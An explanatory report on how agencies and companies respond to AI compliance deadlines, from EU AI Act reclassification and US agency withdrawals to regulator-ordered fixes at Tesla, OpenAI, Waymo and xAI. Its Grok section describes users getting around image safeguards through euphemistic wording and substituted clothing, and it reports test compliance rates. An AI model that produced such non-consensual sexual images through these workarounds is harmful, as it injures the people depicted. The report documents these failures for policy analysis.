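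The New York State Comptroller audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, in December 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one possible violation and the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the department detected about 6% of the violations at companies it had reviewed. In the earlier calculation, downgrading the tool was the hospital's cheapest choice unless the chance of being caught exceeded 58%.

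### Exemptions under the EU AI Act

The drafters of the EU AI Act expected companies to argue that their systems only assist people, and they set conditions for the argument. The Act lists sensitive uses that are normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also do at least one of the following:

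- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its role. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their health or behaviour. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list, and a tool that predicts urgency from a patient's data is almost certainly profiling. The hospital's "advisory" label would therefore not free the vendor from the high-risk requirements in Europe.

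The HHS tool for separated families might fare better under the Act. It mostly turns unstructured data into structured data, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. So the HHS downgrade could be sound under a stricter rule than OMB's, provided the tool does not also evaluate the parents or children.

Article 6(4) of the EU AI Act requires a provider that considers its system not high-risk to document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market or into service, and to show the document to the authorities on request. This makes it harder to invent a reason after a failed test. Under Article 80, a national authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the classification must evaluate the system. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can fine the provider if it misses the deadline. A provider that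 misclassified the system to get around the requirements is liable to a fine even if it then corrects the fault, whereas a company in Texas avoids a fine if it cures a violation within sixty days.

The 2026 amendments left Article 80 unchanged and kept the duty to document the assessment. But until the requirements for the listed uses start in December 2027, a provider gains almost nothing by misclassifying a system. After that, an authority that wants to punish deliberate misclassification will have to show the provider's intent.

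### Distinguishing a correction from an evasion

An authority can seldom prove intent directly, but four kinds of evidence help.

Timing is the easiest to check. It proves little about a single downgrade, such as the hospital's "advisory" label, but it is more informative across many systems. If hospitals downgrade 30% of the tools that fail a gate and 3% of those that pass, an authority should first examine the downgrades that followed failures.

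The strongest evidence for a reclassification is a change in how the system is used, and a new description of the system is not enough. The deployer should be able to point to a function it switched off, a decision that no longer uses the system's output, or a measured drop in how often staff follow that output.

A written reason for reclassifying a system is useful if it explains why the label changed as well as why the new one fits. If the reason was equally true when the organization chose the stricter label, the organization should also admit that its first assessment was wrong. The reason should also apply the rule as written, so "a person reviews the output" is not enough to justify the new label under M-25-21.

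An organization that corrects its labels honestly should sometimes raise them. The systems Brookings matched included 207 with a heavier label in 2024 and roughly 800 without one. If agencies had wrongly labelled 5% of each group and then fixed every error, there would have been about 10 downgrades and 40 upgrades. There were 32 downgrades and 8 upgrades. Random mistakes can't easily account for this pattern, but it doesn't prove evasion, because agencies may have been overcautious in 2024 and the definition changed between the two sets of labels.

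| Downgrade | Published | Reported change in use | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, separated families | Before the deadline | None | Extracts data only, which was already true in 2024 |
| HHS, forms about released children | Before the deadline | Prioritizing no longer mentioned | Extracts data only |
| Energy, two Copilot tools | April 2026 | None | None reported |
| EPA, records system | April 2026 | None | None reported |
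| CBP, traveller identity | July 2026 | None | None |
| DHS, consular database | July 2026 | None | Search function only |

On this evidence, CBP's downgrade is the hardest to defend, since CBP gave no reason for it and removed the earlier answers. The upgrade of Answer Engine counts slightly in favour of DHS as a whole, but a different part of the department made it. The Energy and EPA downgrades may well be correct, because office software and records systems often have little effect on people's rights, but neither agency has published enough to confirm this.

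The two HHS cases depend on facts that the department could easily supply. For the separated-families tool, it could report how often staff find errors in the extracted data and whether placement decisions use that data. For the tool that processes concerns about released children, it could say whether the software still affects the order in which staff read the forms.

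## When do deployers withdraw a system, return it to pilot or change vendor?

Deployers can avoid a requirement by downgrading a system to a less strict category, which keeps it running. They can also shut the system down, return it to pilot or replace it with another vendor's product. Around the April 2026 deadline, US agencies retired some high-impact systems and moved others back to an earlier stage, usually without giving a reason. Clear cases of a deployer changing vendor because a system failed a check are much harder to find.

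### Retired systems

In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed four AI systems it had retired since January, according to FedScoop. Two Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) systems and a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water were high-impact. The fourth, a programming aid at Customs and Border Protection, was not, so the deadline can't have forced the agency to drop it.

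One of the ICE systems was the Hurricane Score, which the agency had used since 2019 on people living under supervision while their immigration cases proceeded. It rated from 1 to 5 how likely each person was to abscond. The factors included past violations, time in the programme and possession of a travel document, according to a letter from the department's chief AI officer that Fortune (2024) described. Officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

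The deadline is a weak explanation for ICE's withdrawal of the Hurricane Score. In the system's January 2026 inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*, DHS already reported testing, an impact assessment, an independent review, monitoring and staff training. It marked the fail-safe as not applicable and cited legal or operational grounds for not offering an appeal. A strict reviewer might have rejected those two answers, and then the deadline could have mattered. But ICE had apparently done most of the required work, so retiring the score would have saved it little effort. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop her guess was that the score had not helped officers as intended.

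The other ICE system screened résumés. ICE first used it in January 2026 and had retired it by July, possibly because of a fault. In autumn 2025, an ICE tool put every applicant whose résumé contained the word "officer" into a four-week online course meant for experienced police, according to The Independent. That included people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers, and who should have had eight weeks of training in person. This happened before January 2026, so it may have been a different tool. ICE may also have had less need for screening as its recruitment drive went on. Its chief information officer told a conference that AI had helped his office sift about 60,000 applications in three or four days, MeriTalk reported.

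Agencies also retire software in ordinary years. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 70 law enforcement uses in DHS's 2024 inventory, seven of which (10%) were already retired. The three high-impact retirements in 2026 were about 6% of the department's high-impact systems. The two shares cover different systems and periods, and the 2024 inventory came out around an earlier compliance deadline, so 10% isn't a reliable measure of normal turnover. Still, three retirements in 2026 are not enough to show that the later deadline had an effect.

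The Department of Labor linked its withdrawals directly to the rule, with a spokesperson telling FedScoop that it had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet federal standards. The spokesperson gave no names or numbers, and the statement would be true even if every system had passed. Labor's previous inventory also had no risk levels, so outsiders can't work out which high-impact systems disappeared. NASA also said it had removed uses that fell short. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, yet a high-impact system that was in a pilot earlier in the year was listed as retired in its April inventory. The pilot may have ended, and the spokesperson may not have counted that as decommissioning.

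An agency could clear up most of the uncertainty about a withdrawal by publishing the date it switched the system off, the safeguard that was missing and how staff now do the work. The Department of Homeland Security instead deleted, without explanation, its whole entry for AskTSA, which helped airport security staff sort and summarize customers' questions.

Switching off a system doesn't undo the decisions staff made with it. If an officer tightened someone's supervision because of a high Hurricane Score, the stricter terms would probably remain until the next case review. A job applicant whom the résumé screener wrongly rejected would stay rejected unless ICE reviewed the files again.

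Withdrawal can also hurt the people the system was helping. If the Coast Guard's tool worked well, retiring it without a good substitute could lead to deaths. Officers without the Hurricane Score might judge people more fairly or rely on cruder rules of their own. OMB's minimum practices apply only to AI, so they don't require an agency that replaces a model with a spreadsheet or an officer's hunch to test the replacement.

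### Back to pilot

An agency that returns a system to pilot can keep using it. OMB set no numerical limit on the size or length of an exempt pilot, so an agency that is running late has a strong incentive to call its system a pilot. The agency keeps most of the system's benefit and doesn't have to justify a waiver.

By July 2026, ICE had moved License Plate Capture and Analysis, a tool that helps investigators trace the movements of vehicles, back to a pilot without giving a reason. The tool had been in operation since September 2025. In January 2026, its independent evaluation and impact assessment were unfinished, and ICE was still working on staff training and a fail-safe, according to MeriTalk. By July, ICE had also deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had previously read "in-progress", Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop.

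Those answers gave little detail, but the public could see from them which safeguards were missing. Now an outsider can't tell whether ICE finished the impact assessment or abandoned it. Even for a pilot, ICE must apply the minimum practices where practicable. It had already started several of them, so it would struggle to argue that they were impracticable.

ICE may have greatly reduced its use of the tool at the same time. The best evidence would be the number of officers using it and plates scanned each month, before and after the change, along with an end date for the trial. If officers scanned as many plates in July as in March, ICE changed only the tool's label. In November 2025, Biometric Update's *ICE’s license plate app quietly expands a nationwide surveillance web* described widespread use of a phone app that lets ICE officers scan plates, though this may not be the same tool.

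OMB wants people to be able to opt out of pilots, but this is little help to drivers who are scanned as they drive past. They can hardly consent to the scan, whereas a patient in a hospital trial can refuse to take part.

Limiting a pilot's size and length greatly reduces the harm a faulty system can do. In the earlier example, about 100 urgent patients who don't speak English at home arrive at the hospital every two weeks, and the triage tool misses 13% of them. Over a year of ordinary use, it would miss about 340. In a month-long pilot on one of three equal shifts, it would assess about 70 such patients and miss nine. But a pilot this small can't show whether a repair has worked. With 70 patients, a tool that still missed 13% would pass the hospital's 3-point test about one time in six. The hospital could safely collect more evidence by running the tool on past records, or by hiding its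 scores from the nurses during the trial.

The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to pre-deployment. FedScoop did not name the four or say how many were retired. A system in pre-deployment should not be in use, so moving one back is closer to withdrawing it than to returning it to pilot. Patients lose any benefit from the tool until the department finishes the safeguards, but they avoid the risk from a tool that it hasn't fully assessed. The department reported complete safeguards for 90 other systems, so it is plausible that it set aside four that weren't ready.

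A system's status in an inventory is still poor evidence of what staff are doing with it. In January, the Department of Homeland Security listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but ICE had been using it since June 2025, according to FedScoop. The department also listed the Coast Guard's rescue tool as a pilot, sixteen months after it became operational. Veterans Affairs may keep better records, but outsiders cannot confirm from the inventory that doctors stopped using the four systems.

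### Changing vendor

Replacing a failed triage tool with a rival's product may be a hospital's quickest fix, since the rival may have trained its model on a more suitable group of patients. But switching can also restart the assessment. Suppose the safety committee tests each tool after four months of use and then allows sixty days for repairs. A department that replaced every failed tool on the last day could run failing tools indefinitely, changing vendor every six months. To prevent this, the committee could require each new tool to pass before its first use, and apply the deadline to the task of sorting patients rather than to each product.

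Changing vendor also lets the hospital blame the old vendor, even when the hospital is at fault. Suppose nurses write shorter notes about patients who speak through an interpreter, and the tool rates urgency from those notes. A rival tool would receive the same short notes and probably miss many of the same patients. The hospital would have spent money and shown the committee a response without fixing the cause.

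Few organizations have publicly switched vendors after a failed check. Deployers have little reason to announce such a switch, because they would be admitting that they had used a faulty tool. Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres in the UK, is a similar case, but it was required to withdraw its system.

In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, ordered Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record staff attendance. The ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024) reports that the organizations had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. According to DLA Piper, Serco had introduced the scanning in May 2017, and the attendance records determined employees' pay. The ICO found that the scanning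 was disproportionate and that Serco had offered staff no alternative. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO issues warning on biometric employee tracking, guidance for businesses*, the ICO gave the organizations three months to stop and to delete the data.

Serco could not have complied by buying another company's face scanner, because the violation was in how it used the technology. The ICO also addressed the order to the organizations that used the scanners, so they could not pass the problem to a supplier. Three months was a realistic deadline because a sports centre can record working hours with cards or timesheets, whereas a hospital has no such simple substitute for triage. The order to delete the data protected employees from later uses of their faces and fingerprints, which switching off the scanners alone would not have done.

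### Replacing Claude at federal agencies

The best recent evidence on how long it takes to change vendor comes from a case with no failed safety gate. In 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, after a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and with fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

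On 27 February, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

Some civilian agencies switched quickly. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. FedScoop found that the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access to Claude at once and waited for guidance. An agency can change the model behind a general chatbot this fast if it already has access to another, but a few days would not be enough to test a new model properly for high-impact work.

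The Pentagon had built much more around Claude. Maven, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Air Force Times (2026), that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software and that some Pentagon staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. He called the cost of replacing the models substantial but gave no figure.

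The switch went faster than that. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. In October, Palantir's technology chief told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). The switch took about seven months in total, slightly over the six allowed. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir is a Pentagon contractor, so both had reasons to describe the change as a success.

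Saunders's estimate may have been too long for Maven because the Pentagon kept the platform and replaced only the model inside it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that exchanging models was simple, but the magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that reworking everything connected to the model is the slow part. A hospital should therefore expect a quick change if its triage tool is a separate screen that nurses consult, and a slow one if the tool also feeds the bed-planning and staffing systems.

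Some staff delayed the work because they expected the government to reverse its decision. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the six-month deadline, according to Air Force Times. Civilian agencies that delayed soon had some justification. On 26 March, a court in California suspended the president's directive, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026). In August, a judge barred a set of measures meant to cut the company off from the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

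The Pentagon was also relying on a second law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Vincent reported in a later article that a group of former officials had asked the judges in October to reconsider. A team that expects a deadline to be lifted has good reason to delay rebuilding its software, even if it could finish in time.

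A new model also makes new mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried staff would trust a replacement too much at first. People who have learned where Claude goes wrong may keep checking for those errors and overlook different ones. At the hospital, nurses who know that the old tool underrates patients with interpreters might keep checking those patients carefully but miss that the new tool underrates people over eighty. The risk to patients could rise for a while after the switch, even if the new tool is more accurate overall.

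Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. A hospital that kept a second triage tool tested and ready could switch within days, and its safety committee could more credibly threaten to turn off the first. But it would have to pay for two tools, and both might fail if the fault is in the nurses' notes.

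## What do companies change when a regulator orders an AI product fixed by a date?

Tesla, OpenAI, Waymo and xAI each changed a product within weeks or months of a regulator's intervention. They mostly changed what the regulator or the public had complained about, and in several cases the underlying fault remained. These companies build their own AI systems, so a regulator can put pressure on the company that can repair them, whereas hospitals and federal agencies often depend on a vendor for repairs.

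| Product | Failure | Demand | Change | Did the harm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance | Names that implied the cars could drive themselves | December 2025: correct the marketing within 60 days | Dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing by mid-February 2026 | The misleading name went, but the order did not cover crashes |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Doubtful legal basis for using personal data, and no age check | April 2023: make a list of changes, most of them by 30 April | Added notices, objection forms and an age question by 28 April | Partly |
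| Waymo robotaxis | Drove past stopped school buses | October 2025: federal investigation, with no date for a repair | Updated the software in November and filed a recall in December | No, violations continued into January 2026 |
| Grok | Made sexualized images of real people | January 2026: explain within days. March 2026: stop at once or pay €100,000 a day | Limited image tools to paying users on 8 January and blocked some requests on 14 January | Public images fell sharply, but testers could still make private ones |

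### Tesla changes a name

Tesla's Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The more advanced Full Self-Driving can also make turns and respond to traffic lights. Both need an attentive driver. In 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with these names. A judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing first.

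Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada, leaving a simpler cruise control as standard. It also dropped the word "Autopilot" from its California marketing. On 17 February the California Department of Motor Vehicles announced that Tesla had complied and would keep its licences. Tesla still disputed the finding and sued to overturn it.

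Tesla fixed the violation, which was a false impression, by removing the word that created it. Anyone could check the result by reading Tesla's website. A less boastful name might also make some drivers more careful, but Tesla did not have to show this, and the department did not test how the cars drove.

Renaming Tesla's Full Self-Driving system would not fix its reported driving faults. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator responsible for vehicle safety, began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and steered into oncoming lanes.

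Settling whether a product is safe can take much longer than releasing a fix. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the cars a software update with more warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into the recall after learning of 20 crashes involving cars that had the update.

### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

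On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, that the chatbot made false statements about people, and that nothing kept young children out. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the authority listed the changes OpenAI had to make before the service could return, most of them due by 30 April.

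OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had published a fuller privacy notice and a form that let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their personal data in training. Users in Italy now had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

OpenAI's fixes were weaker for the harder items on the list. A child could pass the age question by lying, and the authority gave OpenAI until the end of September to introduce a proper age check. The authority also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, but it accepted deletion where correction was technically infeasible. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else had a reliable way to correct a single fact inside a language model, so the company chose deletion, which let it comply on time.

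Completing the list ended the shutdown but did not settle whether OpenAI had trained the model lawfully, and the authority kept investigating. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for training the model without an adequate legal basis and for lacking a proper age check. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

Unlike the hospital's triage tool, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy while OpenAI worked on the changes. This gave the company a strong reason to hurry, and the delay exposed no Italian user to the faults. But people who relied on the chatbot lost it for four weeks, mostly because of issues that had little to do with how they used it.

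### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and red lights flashing. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November. In December it filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, which formally recorded a repair they had already received.

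The Austin school district counted at least five more violations in November after Waymo had told it about software changes, and others in December and January. The district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so it could check the software every school day without relying on Waymo. The company therefore could not close the matter by declaring the software fixed.

One of the January incidents suggests why the update fell short. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Better bus detection would not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the worker's answer overrode that decision. To fix the whole fault, Waymo also had to change how its remote staff answered such questions or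 stop the car from relying on their answers.

The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, arguing that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. That may be true, but Waymo could still have removed a particular danger to children by keeping its cars off the road for a few hours a day.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported. Several of the cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. This was its second such pause of 2026, so whatever it changed after the first had not made freeway driving reliable, although the two pauses may have had different causes. A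 pause removes the danger immediately, so the company can take as long as it needs to fix the problem.

### Grok's first restrictions

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an AI company led by Elon Musk that has the same owner as the social network X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use Grok: chatting with it privately inside X, mentioning the public @Grok account in a thread, and using a standalone app and website. The @Grok account posts its pictures publicly by default. In late December 2025, xAI added to pictures on X, including other people's, an "Edit Image" button that took users to the standalone website.

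Users soon asked Grok to undress people. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January 2026, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were three million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children. It had found 101 such images of children in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000.

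Governments reacted within days. *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) records that on 2 January India's IT ministry demanded that X report within 72 hours on what it had done. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). X could give the explanation Ofcom was asking for without meeting any standard for how Grok should behave.

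On 8 January, X made its first change, limiting image creation by the @Grok account to paying users. Harrison Dupré pointed out that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and the standalone app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). xAI had known about the problem since 28 December, when the @Grok account apologized for a sexualized image of two young girls, so even this step took eleven days.

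The restriction reduced the share of Grok images that showed people in minimal clothing. The nonprofit AI Forensics found such images made up more than half of its sample from the last week of December and close to 10% by 13–14 January, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Some of the drop may have come from bad publicity or fading novelty.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok on the weekend of 10 January and later restored it. Both governments left the social network X running, though some reports, including Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, described the blocks as bans on X. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

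Two days later X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" anywhere in the world. X and xAI would also block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. In the UK, sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, but creating one became an offence only on 6 February (Ofcom, 2026). A company that read the second promise literally could therefore have let British users make these images in private for another three weeks. Nothing public shows whether xAI read it that way.

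### Testing the new safeguards

Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement, the @Grok account mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget reported that Grok still undressed men and that inventive wording could get around the new limits. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a mid-January analysis that found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the content it examined. The share was far lower in AI Forensics' sample, at 10%, probably because the two samples came from different versions of Grok.

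The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the most informative test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases, so ordinary errors may explain some of the other cases in which it didn't produce the image.

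Reuters reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same requests, and all three refused. Reliable refusal of these requests was therefore technically possible in January 2026. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts.

X and xAI had blocked only the particular requests that led to complaints. The underlying fault was that Grok would turn a picture of a real person into a sexual image without that person's consent. Users could still ask for leotards instead of bikinis, or replace explicit words with innocent-sounding ones such as "paint" and "floss", which the companies said users had adopted to get past the safeguards. To repair the fault, xAI would need to check the finished picture as well as the request in all three versions of Grok.

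Fixing an AI product takes staff as well as software. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X and xAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

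### What regulators have decided since

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a centre that works against online sexual abuse, sued X and xAI because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The companies told the court that filters now rejected illegal requests. Offlimits produced screenshots of sexualized images it had made from a real person's photo after xAI said it had added safeguards. On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked, according to *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026).

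The court barred the companies from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, and from making or distributing sexual images of children in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use Grok to make such images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives.

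This order is much harder to satisfy with a narrow fix, because it covers the result whatever words the user types. Its weakness is that the companies must confirm in writing how they have complied, but Offlimits is largely responsible for checking whether that is true. A defendant that kept violating the order would also reach the penalty cap after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to go back to court to seek a new penalty.

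Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar view of the evidence but had less power to act on it. In June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards, but found that the companies had not shown these were effective. It recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards. The companies rejected the findings but committed to some of the recommended measures. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said his office could not effectively enforce the law.

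The Canadian investigation also found that xAI could not estimate how many harmful deepfakes people had made with the standalone version, because it had no reliable way to count them. Without that number, a company can hardly show that its safeguards have reduced the harm.

In the UK, Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it had announced no decision eleven months after opening the case. Ofcom ran its own audit of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). During the investigation, Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom pointed it out, and Ofcom, without making a finding, dropped the part of the case about protecting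 children from pornography.

Six days later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X "has changed" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He may not have been referring to Grok, because X had also made promises to Ofcom about hate and terrorist posts.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones. None of these authorities has publicly confirmed that Grok no longer makes the images.

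### Why some repairs were more complete than others

Companies responded fastest when a regulator described the fault exactly, as when Tesla knew which word to remove and X knew which accounts could get past its age check. But a company will usually fix only what the regulator describes. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reported hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and 85% within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, as promised, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal posts, as Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reported.

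A regulator can avoid this by defining success as an outcome, as the Amsterdam court did, but a ban with no tolerance for error is difficult to verify. If a tester sent Grok 300 varied requests and it refused them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 images. A regulator would have to either run thousands of tests or state a failure rate it would accept, and few would want to announce an acceptable number of sexual images made without consent.

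Retesting exposed the incomplete repairs. Austin's bus cameras, the Reuters reporters' photos and Offlimits' screenshots all contradicted a company's account of its fix, and none of them required access to the company's code. Regulators find paperwork easier to review than behaviour, and the UK's privacy regulator closed a case about Snap's chatbot after the company revised its risk assessment. Sexual images of children are the worst category in Grok's case and also the hardest to test, because possessing one is a crime in the UK even if a computer made it. Nobody outside the authorities could lawfully test Grok with a child's photo the way the reporters safely tested it with their own.

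It also mattered whether the company could switch off the dangerous feature without shutting down the rest of the product. Waymo could stop driving on freeways and keep most of its business. OpenAI couldn't isolate the problem in Italy because the authority objected to the data used to train the whole model, so Italians lost all of ChatGPT. xAI, by contrast, could have disabled the editing of photos of people and left the rest of Grok running, which would have stopped most of the harm on the first day while it built better safeguards.

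X first restricted only one version of the feature. Someone whom the @Grok account refused could still press "Edit Image" and make the picture on the standalone website. To stop the harm, a regulator has to cover every version of the product, but Ofcom concluded in February that UK law did not let it investigate illegal images made with standalone Grok.

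## How good is the evidence handed in, and who checks it?

Bus cameras and test photos exposed the incomplete repairs at Waymo and xAI, but few AI systems can be observed from outside in this way. More often, an authority has only what the organization hands in. That may be minimal evidence, which fills the required field but would look much the same if the fault remained. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's triage tool writes to the safety committee that it has retrained the model. The letter is minimal evidence because the vendor would probably have sent the same one if the retraining had achieved nothing.

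### From a letter to an outside test

How far a document should reassure the committee depends on how much likelier it is to appear after a real repair than after a failed one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, expresses this in odds, with *E* as the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{fixed}\mid E)}{P(\text{not fixed}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{fixed})}{P(\text{not fixed})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{fixed})}{P(E\mid\text{not fixed})}$$

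Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the retraining worked. The vendor always sends its letter if the retraining worked, and sends it 95% of the time if it failed. The letter should raise the committee's confidence from 50% to 51%. A retest on 100 urgent patients who don't speak English at home is far more informative. If the retraining cut their error rate to 6%, the rate for English speakers, the tool would pass about 87% of the time, compared with 15% if nothing had changed. A pass should raise the committee's confidence from 50% to 85%.

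That assumes the vendor ran the test once. If it ran five tests, each on a different hundred patients, and submitted only the best result, an unrepaired tool would produce at least one pass 55% of the time. The committee would see the same figures but should be only 65% confident that the tool had been repaired. It needs to know who ran the test and whether they had to report every result.

From weakest to strongest, the main types of evidence are:

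| Evidence | At the hospital | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The vendor writes that the tool now complies | It costs nothing to write, true or not |
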